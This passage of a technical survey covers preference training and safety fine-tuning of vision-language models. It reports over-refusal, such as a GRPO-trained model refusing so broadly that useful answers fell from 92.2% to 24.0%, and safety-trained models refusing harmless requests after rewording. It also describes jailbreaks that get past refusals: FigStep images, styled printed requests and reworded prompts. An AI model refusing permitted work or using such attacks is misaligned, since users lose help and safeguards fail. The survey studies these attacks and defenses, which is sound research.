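On-policy pairs also need good labels. Yu, Hong and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-VL-30B, a much newer model than LLaVA-1.5, and chose the pairs in two ways. With a coarse outcome-based filter, the average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When an AI judge instead checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, the average rose to 82.7. Judging only by outcome can reward an answer that misreads a chart but still reaches the right number. DPO can therefore make a strong current model worse, and even the better method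 gained only 1.6 points.

### Adding the SFT loss for reasoning

Mixed preference optimization (MPO), from 2024, aims at multimodal reasoning, where answers contain many steps. Its pairs are answers from models, grouped by whether the final result is correct. A correct and an incorrect solution often share most of their steps, so pushing down the incorrect one can make the shared steps less likely too. MPO counters this by combining a preference loss with the SFT loss. Yu, Hong and colleagues give a simplified form, which for answers of normal length is practically

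$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SFT part. In the earlier example, the better answer had a log-ratio of +2 in one case and −1 in the other, with the same DPO loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the SFT part makes the second case 0.3 worse. It has the same purpose as mDPO's anchor, but it depends on the answer's probability itself, not on a comparison with the reference model.

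The SFT part also brings back the weaknesses of SFT. It reinforces everything in the chosen answer, including a wrong step that happened to lead to the right result. Outcome-based filtering worked poorly on Qwen3-VL-30B, which suggests that this matters, although that experiment did not test MPO's original dataset.

### Are the variants compared fairly?

The published results allow only a partial comparison of these methods. The mDPO, CHiP and SymMPO papers each include a DPO model trained on the same pairs, which is the right control for a change to the loss. The SymMPO paper also includes a retrained mDPO. None of these papers, nor the PEA-DPO paper, compares CHiP, SymMPO and PEA-DPO when trained on the same model and data, so these three methods can't be ranked reliably.

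The published scores are a poor substitute. These are the shares of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object that three of the papers report for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | mDPO paper (2024) | SymMPO paper (2025) | PEA-DPO paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 56.5% | 53.6% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 12.9% | – |
| mDPO | 35.7% | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| OPA-DPO | – | 6.1% | 13.0% |

The three papers report nearly the same rate for the untrained model, so their tests seem to be similar. But the rate after DPO was 49.0% in one paper and 12.9% in another. Differences in the preference pairs and training settings together changed the result by 36 points, whereas switching from DPO to mDPO changed it by at most 13 points, and in opposite directions in the two papers. OPA-DPO's rate doubles between two papers, even though the released model should be the same in both.

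Some rows in the comparison tables are also misleading. The mDPO and PEA-DPO papers list RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5-13B, but RLHF-V was trained from Muffin, so a reader would compare its 12.2% with the wrong starting point. Wang and colleagues do warn that such rows are not directly comparable.

There is decent evidence that contrasting images helps with questions that require looking at the image, but the evidence for any particular method is weaker. Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with a lot of room for improvement. The choice of preference pairs probably matters more than the choice among these losses.

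### What DPO costs

Preference pairs are the main expense. RLHF-V needed only 1,400, but people had to find and rewrite every false phrase. SymMPO used AI models to produce its 21,400 pairs, which is cheaper but adds the models' errors to the data.

DPO training keeps one extra model in memory, the frozen reference, so a 7B policy requires 14 billion parameters in total, compared with 40 billion for LLaVA-RLHF. With a fixed set of pairs, a team can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance. Standard DPO processes two answers per example. The image pairs in mDPO and CHiP add a third pass through the policy, and SymMPO needs five passes. Training LLaVA-1.6-7B with CHiP took about three hours on four H100 processors, a small fraction of what instruction tuning required for LLaVA-1.5, even allowing for the faster hardware.

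DPO avoids the most work by not sampling answers during training. On-policy methods still require some of this work, because they generate and label new answers for each model, and again whenever the policy has changed enough to make different mistakes.

The trained models also tend to mention less of what is in an image. On AMBER, coverage fell from 61.0% to 57.8% for LLaVA-1.6 with CHiP, and from 51.0% to 46.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with PEA-DPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a more conservative strategy that avoids uncertain claims. Their model gained 2.5 points on MMStar, a test of general visual ability, and lost 1.3 on the MMMU validation set.

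## Feedback from AI models instead of people

People labelled or corrected the preference data for LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF. With AI feedback, a model does this instead, and the labels can be used for either reinforcement learning or DPO. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, Silkie, RLAIF-V, SIMA and LLaVA-Critic all use the plain DPO loss, so they differ mainly in which models write and judge the answers.

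### A stronger model rates the answers

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V as the annotator, and *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) described a larger version of the same dataset. For each of its 82,400 instructions, the researchers sampled answers from at least four models in a pool of 12 that included GPT-4V. GPT-4V was then given the image and rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The researchers paired the answers and labelled the one with the higher average rating as preferred, which gave 399,400 pairs.

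Averaging the ratings can favor the less faithful answer. If two answers have the same ethics rating, one rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness scores higher than one rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for faithfulness.

Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat, a model of about 7 billion parameters, further trained with DPO on these pairs. On the MME test, the perception score rose from 1,439 to 1,540 and the reasoning score from 363 to 397. The MMHal-Bench rating rose only from 2.89 to 3.02.

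Two controls show that the ratings contained real information. The perception score fell to 1,334 when the team ignored the ratings and always marked the longest answer as better, and to 1,210 when they always marked GPT-4V's own answer as better. However, plain SFT on GPT-4V's answers worked at least as well as learning from its ratings on two tests. It scored 1,583 on perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, where Silkie scored 49.9.

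GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The 2023 paper reported 83% on 100 comparisons. Samples this small leave a margin of error of at least six percentage points, so the match with human agreement is only approximate.

### An open model checks each claim

A weaker judge can still give useful labels if its task is easier. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) breaks an answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions. A small language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. The judge, an open vision-language model, answers each question from the image and rejects the claim if "no" is more probable than "yes".

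Suppose a model describes the fridge photo from earlier in six claims, and the judge gives these made-up probabilities:

| Claim as a question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fridge open? | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepted |
| Is there a box of strawberries? | 0.93 | 0.05 | accepted |
| Are there several yogurts? | 0.88 | 0.10 | accepted |
| Are the strawberries next to the yogurts? | 0.52 | 0.45 | accepted |
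| Is one yogurt strawberry-flavored? | 0.30 | 0.66 | rejected |
| Is there a milk bottle in the door? | 0.15 | 0.82 | rejected |

The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S = -n_{\text{rej}} = -2$$

A second answer with only one rejected claim scores −1, so it becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair, even if it makes only two claims and is therefore half false. Scoring by the share of rejected claims would reverse the order, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that counting them gave more accurate pairs. To avoid favoring short answers, they removed pairs with a very short preferred answer until the average difference in length was below one word.

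LLaVA-NeXT-34B judged answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B one claim at a time. The team ran four rounds of training, each with 4,000 instructions, at most two answer pairs per instruction, and new answers from the latest version of the model. The share of the smaller model's Object HalBench descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, and its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 63.5% to 32.3%. The judge's own descriptions contained an invented object 12.6% of the time. The smaller model can do better than its judge because checking a single claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors.

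The paper also compares these AI labels with the human corrections from RLHF-V, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each with the same images and questions. After training on the human data, 28.5% of descriptions had an invented object, compared with 10.1% after training on the AI-labelled pairs. The AI-labelled pairs consist entirely of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers, while the RLHF-V data contain none, so this gap doesn't show that the AI labels were more accurate. Replacing the better answers in the AI-labelled pairs with human-corrected ones raised the rate to 25.7%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who wrote the answers, which fits the earlier evidence for on-policy data.

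### A model scores its own answers

If no better judge is available, a model can judge itself. SIMA has a model evaluate its own responses, then trains it on the resulting preference pairs. This can work because a model's responses often don't use all the information it has. LLaVA-1.5, for example, described a clock and then denied that there was one.

The clearest numbers come from Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who used OmniLMM-12B both to write the answers and to check their claims. The model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. On 146 answers that people checked, the share with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. On MMHal-Bench, the rate fell only from 36.5% to 32.3%, a difference of four questions.

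Self-scoring can correct errors introduced while generating the text, but it adds no information about the image. If the vision encoder misses an object, the same model will probably miss it again when checking the claim.

A model trained with DPO can also choose among its own answers when someone uses it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

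In one test, dividing by $T$ changed the chosen answers from 7.7 words shorter than average to 3.9 words longer. Picking the best of 32 answers lowered the 7B model's Object HalBench rate from 10.5% to 6.8%, but it requires generating 32 answers for every question.

LLaVA-Critic is a compromise between an outside judge and self-scoring. It fine-tunes a separate critic model to score answers from LLaVA-OneVision, then applies DPO in several rounds.

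### How often AI judges are right

VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench test judges directly. A judge sees an image, a question and two answers, and has to pick the answer that the benchmark marks as better. Guessing would get 50% right. In April 2026, Yu, Hong and colleagues published these scores, leaving out ties:

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 78.3% |
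| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75.8% | 65.5% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 74.3% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on both (88.8% and 86.5%), but the paper leaves it out of the overall averages because it may have seen test items in training. Even GPT-5.4 disagreed with the benchmark on about one comparison in five. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on VL-RewardBench by 1.4 points but lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's by 5.3.

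Li, Xie and colleagues warned that GPT-4V's ratings may be biased toward answers that resemble its own, and toward detailed answers in general. They also noticed that its helpfulness and faithfulness ratings had very similar distributions, and suspected that an answer's helpfulness raises its faithfulness rating.

AI judges also miss visual details. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. For their own benchmark, they therefore gave the text-only GPT-4 a description of each image that people had corrected and extended. These descriptions averaged 706 words. A human checker agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. The checker saw each verdict before assessing it, which may have inflated both figures.

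Comparing videos may be harder still. In *SafeSora* (2024), GPT-4o's agreement with people on which of two generated videos they preferred fell toward chance as the number of frames increased, though its agreement on whether a video was harmful was high. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is a reason to test a judge separately for each kind of label.

### How a judge's errors reach the trained model

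DPO treats a wrong label like any other. Suppose a judge mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of similar pairs at random. With $d$ as the DPO margin in favor of the truly better answer, the average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

and the minimum is at

$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, the best margin is 2.2. It falls to 0.7 with a third wrong and to zero with half wrong. Random errors therefore weaken what the model learns but don't reverse it.

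Consistent errors are worse. If a judge picks the longer of two equally accurate answers 80% of the time, the same formula gives a margin of 1.4 in favor of the longer answer, and the model learns to write longer answers. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't help, because the new labels have the same bias.

*RLAIF-V* provides an unusually direct test of label quality. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of data from different judges, and had people check the pairs:

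| Judge and method | Pairs people accepted | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V, pairs from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |

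The two rows for LLaVA-NeXT-34B are the most informative, since only the judging method differs. When the model scored whole answers, its labels were almost useless for training, but training on its checks of single claims cut the hallucination rate by more than half. Label accuracy is not the only factor. The VLFeedback pairs were slightly more accurate than those from OmniLMM-12B but led to more hallucination, perhaps because other models had written most of the answers.

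### Rubrics written for each question

Claim checks catch false statements but not omissions, and they don't measure whether an answer is useful. Rubrics cover completeness and usefulness better. Yu, Hong and colleagues built a pool of 300,000 questions, each with its own checklist. They kept questions on which four open models disagreed, had several frontier models write criteria, and merged the criteria. Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is labeled essential or additional.

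An open judge gives each criterion a score $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. It does this three times, and the median counts. With $w_k$ as the weights, the total is

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Take a made-up question about the difference between two bars in a chart. Answer B misreads both bars but happens to get the right difference:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both bars correctly (essential) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
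| Gives the right difference (essential) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| States the unit (additional) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions that the axis does not start at zero (additional) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 3 |

Filtering by the final result alone would rate these answers as equally good. With the rubric, A and B form a preference pair. The better answer must meet nearly all essential criteria, the worse one must clearly fail on them, and their total scores must differ by at least 5.

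The policy, Qwen3-VL-30B, generated 32 answers to each question, and DPO used up to four pairs per question. With rubrics, the policy gained 1.9 points on AI2D (diagrams), 0.7 on ChartQA (charts) and 2.1 on M3CoT (reasoning), the three public tests used in the earlier comparison with outcome-based filtering. The training questions came from the same three collections, so these gains are not evidence that the policy improved on other kinds of questions.

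In a second experiment, which used the broader pool and a private benchmark, training raised the original model's score from 59.5 to 61.0. The larger rise emphasized in the abstract starts from 52.4, the original model's score when instructed to be concise. Without the special role of essential criteria, the trained model scored 58.4, below the original.

Rubrics also improved the judge. Qwen3-VL-30B's score rose from 65.5% to 73.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 75.8% to 82.1% on Multimodal RewardBench. Its average over five benchmarks reached 74.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 74.9%. This comparison favors the smaller model, because it had a checklist with reference answers from frontier models and GPT-5.4 did not. Rubrics made both Qwen models slightly worse on one of the five benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge. If the frontier models misread an image when writing a rubric, the judge will mark correct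 answers as wrong.

### Training the judge together with the model

A fixed judge may become less reliable as the model it judges changes. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues therefore train two copies of the same model together, a Generator that writes answers and a Critic that judges them. They call the method PrefMind.

Training starts from 39,369 labelled pairs, of which 30,000 concern helpfulness and 9,369 contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. The paper treats all the labels as human, but the safety pairs come from the Safe RLHF-V dataset, where GPT-4o may have produced some of the labels.

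For each pair of answers, the Critic writes a critique and picks one. The Generator reads the critique without seeing the Critic's choice, then makes its own choice. The Critic reads the Generator's comments and chooses again. A choice that matches the label scores +1 and one that doesn't scores −1, with a bonus of 0.5 for correcting an initial mistake. Each pair appears in both orders, and choosing correctly in both adds another point, which discourages picking an answer because of its position.

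If the Generator's choice and the Critic's final choice are both correct, the Generator writes an improved version of the better answer. The Critic compares the two versions without knowing which is new, and this comparison determines the Generator's reward. Both models learn to judge from human labels, while the reward for new answers comes from AI feedback.

Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL at three sizes. The scores are averages over eight measures of safety, open-ended answers and general ability, with GPT-4.1 as the judge where a test needed one:

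| Model size | No further training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | PrefMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| 4B | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| 8B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind had the best average at 4B and 8B but not at 2B. Almost half of the 8B model's gain came from one test, MM-SafetyBench, where its score rose from 55.9 to 69.4. The training settings list only one random seed, so small differences, such as the 1.3 points over PPO at 4B, could be due to chance.

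The discussion between the two models contributed less than one would expect from the design. A version without it, in which the Generator answered the question directly, still reached 58.7, 73.0 and 74.7. In the 4B training run, the Critic was also less accurate after receiving the Generator's comments than before. Using one model for both roles gained only 0.4 points at 4B, compared with 2.4 for two separate models.

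GRPO's results at 4B show why a reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers is not enough. The conventional reward model was right 79.8% of the time, more often than PrefMind's Critic at 76.9%. Yet on the safety test SIUO, GRPO raised the share of safe answers from 43.7% to 70.7% while the share of effective ones fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. The share that were both safe and effective fell from 40.7% to 9.6%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to refuse too broadly.

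### What AI feedback costs

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. *VLFeedback* gives prices for both, as do three papers on other kinds of labels: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) on preferences between text summaries, *ACT as Human* (2025) on sorting images into classes, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) on labelling comments as hate speech.

| Source | What one label covers | AI | Human |
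|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Choice between two summaries | $0.06 | $0.67 |
| *VLFeedback* | Ratings of about four answers about an image | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| *ACT as Human* | Class of an image | $0.002 | $0.08 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Class of a comment | $0.001 | $0.083 |

Rating all the answers in VLFeedback with an AI model would cost about $330, at $0.004 each. The saving over human labels is less certain, because the paper's table implies that they cost 125 times as much, while its text gives 45 times. Checking the AI labels also reduces the saving. In *ACT as Human*, labelling 50,000 images with GPT-4o cost $100, but running a second pass to find likely errors and having people correct 10% of the images raised the total to $600, compared with $4,000 for human labelling alone.

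Using open models as judges avoids the fee but requires computation. For the 7B model in *RLAIF-V*, generating and judging answers took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, while training took only six hours. Producing the data thus took 384 processor-hours, nearly twice as many as the whole training of LLaVA-1.5. Rubric scoring takes 96 judgments per question, three for each of 32 answers. PrefMind requires six written judgments per pair before the Generator attempts a new answer, and it keeps four models in memory (two in training and two frozen references).

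The rubrics can be reused for a new model, so only the answers and scores have to be new. Preference pairs can also transfer to some extent. The first round of data from OmniLMM-12B reduced hallucination in four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, but any mistakes in the labels would have passed to those models too.

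## Fine-tuning for safety

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests and keep answering harmless ones, mostly with SFT or DPO. A vision-language model usually needs it even if its underlying language model has already had safety training.

### Why refusals weaken

The FigStep attack shows that refusals learned from typed requests often fail when part of a request arrives as a picture. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, meaning that the model can interpret the picture well enough to answer, but its learned refusals do not carry over.

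Instruction tuning on images adds to the problem by weakening refusals of typed requests too. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared three vision-language models with their original language models, giving both the same harmful text and no image. These are the shares of requests they did not refuse:

| Model | XSTest, before → after instruction tuning | AdvBench, before → after |
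|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.5% → 26.5% | 3.3% → 6.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.5% → 10.0% | 0.4% → 2.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% → 16.5% | 0% → 19.0% |

A program counted every response without a standard refusal phrase, so some of the counted responses may have been harmless. The models also became more willing to answer in general. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 74% for the language model it was built on.

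Harmful examples in the training data explain part of the change. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, fewer than one in a thousand. After Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the models, the 7B model still answered 22.5% of the harmful XSTest questions, but the 13B model answered only 6.5%, close to the original 5.5%. Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so this doesn't prove that harmless data alone weakens refusals. The flagged examples weakened refusals more when training changed only small add-on matrices instead of the whole language model, where removing them lowered the 7B model's rate from 31.0% to 21.5%.

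### A small set of refusals

The standard remedy is to fine-tune the model on a small set of image-question pairs in which harmful requests get a refusal and harmless ones get an ordinary answer. Zong and colleagues built the first public dataset of this kind for vision-language models, VLGuard. Its training set has 2,000 images from existing collections, covering privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. The 1,023 harmless images each have one harmless and one harmful question, and the 977 harmful images have one question each. GPT-4V wrote the text for all of the roughly 3,000 pairs.

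A photo of a parked car, for instance, might be paired with a harmless question about its color and a harmful one about how to steal it. The same picture appears with both an answer and a refusal, so the model has to use the question to decide which to give.

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where both parts are the usual SFT loss, one on refusals and the other on ordinary answers, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. A team can mix VLGuard into the instruction-tuning data or train on it afterwards together with some ordinary examples. Zong and colleagues used 5,000 of these. Both approaches worked well on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

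| Harmful requests answered | Original | VLGuard afterwards | VLGuard mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions about harmless images | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Questions about harmful images | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| FigStep (requests printed in a picture) | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, with added text that urges the model to agree | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test images come from the same collections as the training images and GPT-4V wrote the questions for both sets of images. FigStep is a more independent test. After training on a version of VLGuard without privacy examples, the model also refused questions about images that reveal private information, so it had not just memorized the categories.

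Fine-tuning on a few hundred images was enough to stop most plain harmful requests. More data mainly helped against the added text in the last row. Zong and colleagues found that an attack that optimizes the image itself still made the fine-tuned models more harmful, though less so than the originals.

Text-only safety data had less effect, lowering the FigStep rate only from 90.4% to 87.0% even though it stopped harmful typed requests. On SafeBench, however, Hu and colleagues found that text-only training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate to 96.4%. They used different training examples, and their test suffered from visual leakage.

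### Refusals that depend on one word

A model can get a low loss on VLGuard without learning to recognize harm. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that more than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions start with the same common question word, while another opening word occurs only in harmful requests. The opening word does not make a request dangerous, but in this dataset it is a good predictor of whether the model should refuse.

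Suppose the common question word starts 80% of the 1,023 harmless questions and, say, 5% of the roughly 2,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. That is about 820 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones. A model that answers every question starting with this word would be right on 89% of them, so learning the shortcut lowers the SFT loss.

Chen and colleagues tested for this by rewording requests without changing their meaning. They rewrote harmful requests to start with the word typical of harmless questions, and harmless requests to start with the word found only in harmful ones. For harmful requests, they tried three rewordings and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test questions, including two unlearning methods that the paper proposes as a remedy:

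| Training | Harmful requests answered, original → reworded | Harmless requests refused, original → reworded | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 78.5% |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% | 78.2% |
| VLGuard, afterwards | 0.2% → 46.8% | 2.7% → 90.8% | 78.0% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% | 77.3% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% | 77.0% |

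Allowing three tries explains much of the size of the effect. With one rewording, the model with VLGuard mixed in answered 24.7% of the harmful requests. Three independent tries at that rate would succeed 57% of the time, close to the 55% in the table. Answering a quarter of the requests is still a large failure for a model that had refused nearly all of them. The measure may also be too strict, because it counted any answer related to the harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer contained nothing dangerous.

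The controls support the explanation. Rewordings without the special opening word had little effect, so rewording in general does not cause the failure. When Chen and colleagues hid that word from the model, it became much more likely to refuse harmful requests. When they hid the word associated with refusals, it became less likely to refuse harmless ones. The model without safety training did not start refusing harmless requests after the rewording, so that problem must come from the safety training.

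An automated search for disruptive text to add to a request raised the rate only to 5.5%. But this is a weak test of general robustness, because the team ran the search on a single harmful request and the original model, then applied the resulting text to everything else.

### Removing harmful answers instead of teaching refusals

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content while keeping its other abilities. Because this training doesn't use refusals as target answers, the model should have less opportunity to link refusals to particular words.

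Negative preference optimization (NPO) is like DPO with only the worse half of each pair. With $x$ as a harmful training example, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Training lowers the probability of $x$ relative to the reference model, but the pressure fades as the gap grows. This matters because lowering a probability without limit can damage the whole model. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and an initial pressure of 1, the pressure falls to 0.54 at a log-ratio of −10 and to 0.09 at −30.

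Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the vectors inside the language model instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the vectors at a chosen layer, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training moves the vectors for harmful material toward $v$, which leaves the later layers little meaningful information to use. Chen and colleagues combined both methods with the SFT loss on ordinary answers because unlearning alone often made the models unstable.

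As the table above shows, both methods held up much better than ordinary safety training when requests were reworded. The abstract reports a 60% lower attack success rate and 84% fewer needless refusals, but these figures are percentage-point differences on the reworded requests. On the original wording, ordinary safety training let through slightly fewer harmful requests.

Unlearning also produces a different kind of safe response. After RMU, 94% of the responses to harmful requests were irrelevant text and only 5% were refusals. After NPO, 46% were irrelevant text and 51% were refusals. Irrelevant text is harmless, but it gives no explanation, so a user with a legitimate question might not understand what went wrong.

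This also makes the over-refusal figures hard to interpret. They count only explicit refusals, so they would miss cases where an unlearned model responds to a harmless but sensitive question with irrelevant text. The small loss in VQAv2 accuracy shows that the model still handles ordinary questions, but those rarely touch on sensitive subjects.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took an even more indirect approach in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, fine-tuning models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about 700 generated pictures of threatening scenes, such as surveillance centers and warning displays. The training data contained no refusals or safety labels. The researchers report fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal, and suggest that the pictures make the model more vigilant. A simpler possibility is that the model picked up some caution from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all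 the answers.

### Does unlearning on text cover images?

Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful combinations of text and images. Since the language model writes every answer, changing it with text alone might be enough. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this by training only the language model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + D_{\text{KL}}$$

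The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely, the middle term trains the model to refuse, and the KL term keeps answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. Unlike the methods in *Safety Mirage*, this method uses refusals as target answers.

They measured success rates on two collections of attacks that combine text and images. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with training times on one L4 processor:

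| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| SFT on varied attacks with images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| SFT on FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |

Text-only unlearning carried over to images and took about a sixth of the training time. It also worked on LLaVA-1.6, where both rates fell to about 2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images did not fall, but LLaVA-1.5's reward-model score on ordinary text questions dropped from 0.49 to 0.31.

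Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with images offers no benefit. The experiment can't really show this, because the FigStep data cover far fewer kinds of harm than the text data. They acknowledge that the range of harm matters more than whether the examples include images. In the two FigStep rows, unlearning beat SFT on the same images. There is no such comparison for text, so it isn't clear that text-only SFT on the same data would have done worse.

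The later paper *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found the same transfer but also a weakness. The team used the same loss on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in different ways. After the models were trained to unlearn on text, Llama Guard judged fewer than 0.5% of their responses to FigStep images harmful. The team then made 90 new images with printed requests in 11 styles, such as role-play or another language. These recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behavior, according to the paper's introduction, which also gives a success rate of 19.2% for such attacks. The two figures probably differ because of how successes were counted, since a program that looks for refusal phrases also counts broken or meaningless text as a success. Even the lower figure shows that a good FigStep score does not mean a model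 is safe against printed requests in general.

Unlearning on images carried over to text less reliably. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 13.9% of 72 harmful typed requests, IDEFICS to 9.7% and InstructBLIP to 2.8%. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model connects images and text.

The proposed remedy, CrossInf, uses a small set of examples from the other medium to estimate which parts of the language model most affect behavior in that medium, and then applies unlearning only to those parts. For LLaVA-1.5, this added about 4% to the training time and lowered the rate of harmful answers to typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4%, or from ten answers to one. With so few requests, the effect of how many parts are trained is hard to separate from chance. Training the top 10% or 50% left one harmful answer, but training the top 30% left four.

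### The same question with a safe and an unsafe image

A more direct way to prevent shortcuts based on wording is to keep the question fixed and change the image. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 53,101 requests, including 10,115 pairs that do this. In each pair, the question sounds harmless, but one of the images makes it unsafe. For example, a question about planning an event means something different next to a photo of a riot.

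The researchers made the second image of each pair with an editing model, adding the danger in some cases and removing it in others. If they had edited all the unsafe images, the fine-tuned model could have learned to refuse whenever it detected signs of editing. Three AI judges then voted on whether each request was safe, and the researchers kept a pair only if the two images led to opposite verdicts.

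Training starts with SFT, then uses a DPO loss on pairs of answers plus the image term from mDPO, which compares the same answer across two images. Here the second image is an intact picture that calls for a different response, rather than the damaged copy used in mDPO. The preferred image is the unsafe one if the answer is a refusal and the safe one if the answer is helpful. Neither a general tendency to refuse nor a link between refusals and a particular word can lower the image term.

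Wu and colleagues compared this training with preference training on other datasets, starting from the same SFT model each time. The scores are the average share of harmless responses on eight safety benchmarks:

| Model | Original | After SFT | Best other dataset | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 87.1% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
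| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | 90.5% | 95.3% | 96.4% |

The best of the other datasets was MM-RLHF for Qwen2-VL, Safe RLHF-V for InternVL3.5 and SPA-VL for Qwen3-VL. The advantage over each was only about one point, but it was three to four points on VLSBench. This fits the purpose of the image pairs, since VLSBench is designed to keep the danger from showing in the text. For Qwen2-VL, removing the image pairs or replacing the contrasting images with random crops worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal.

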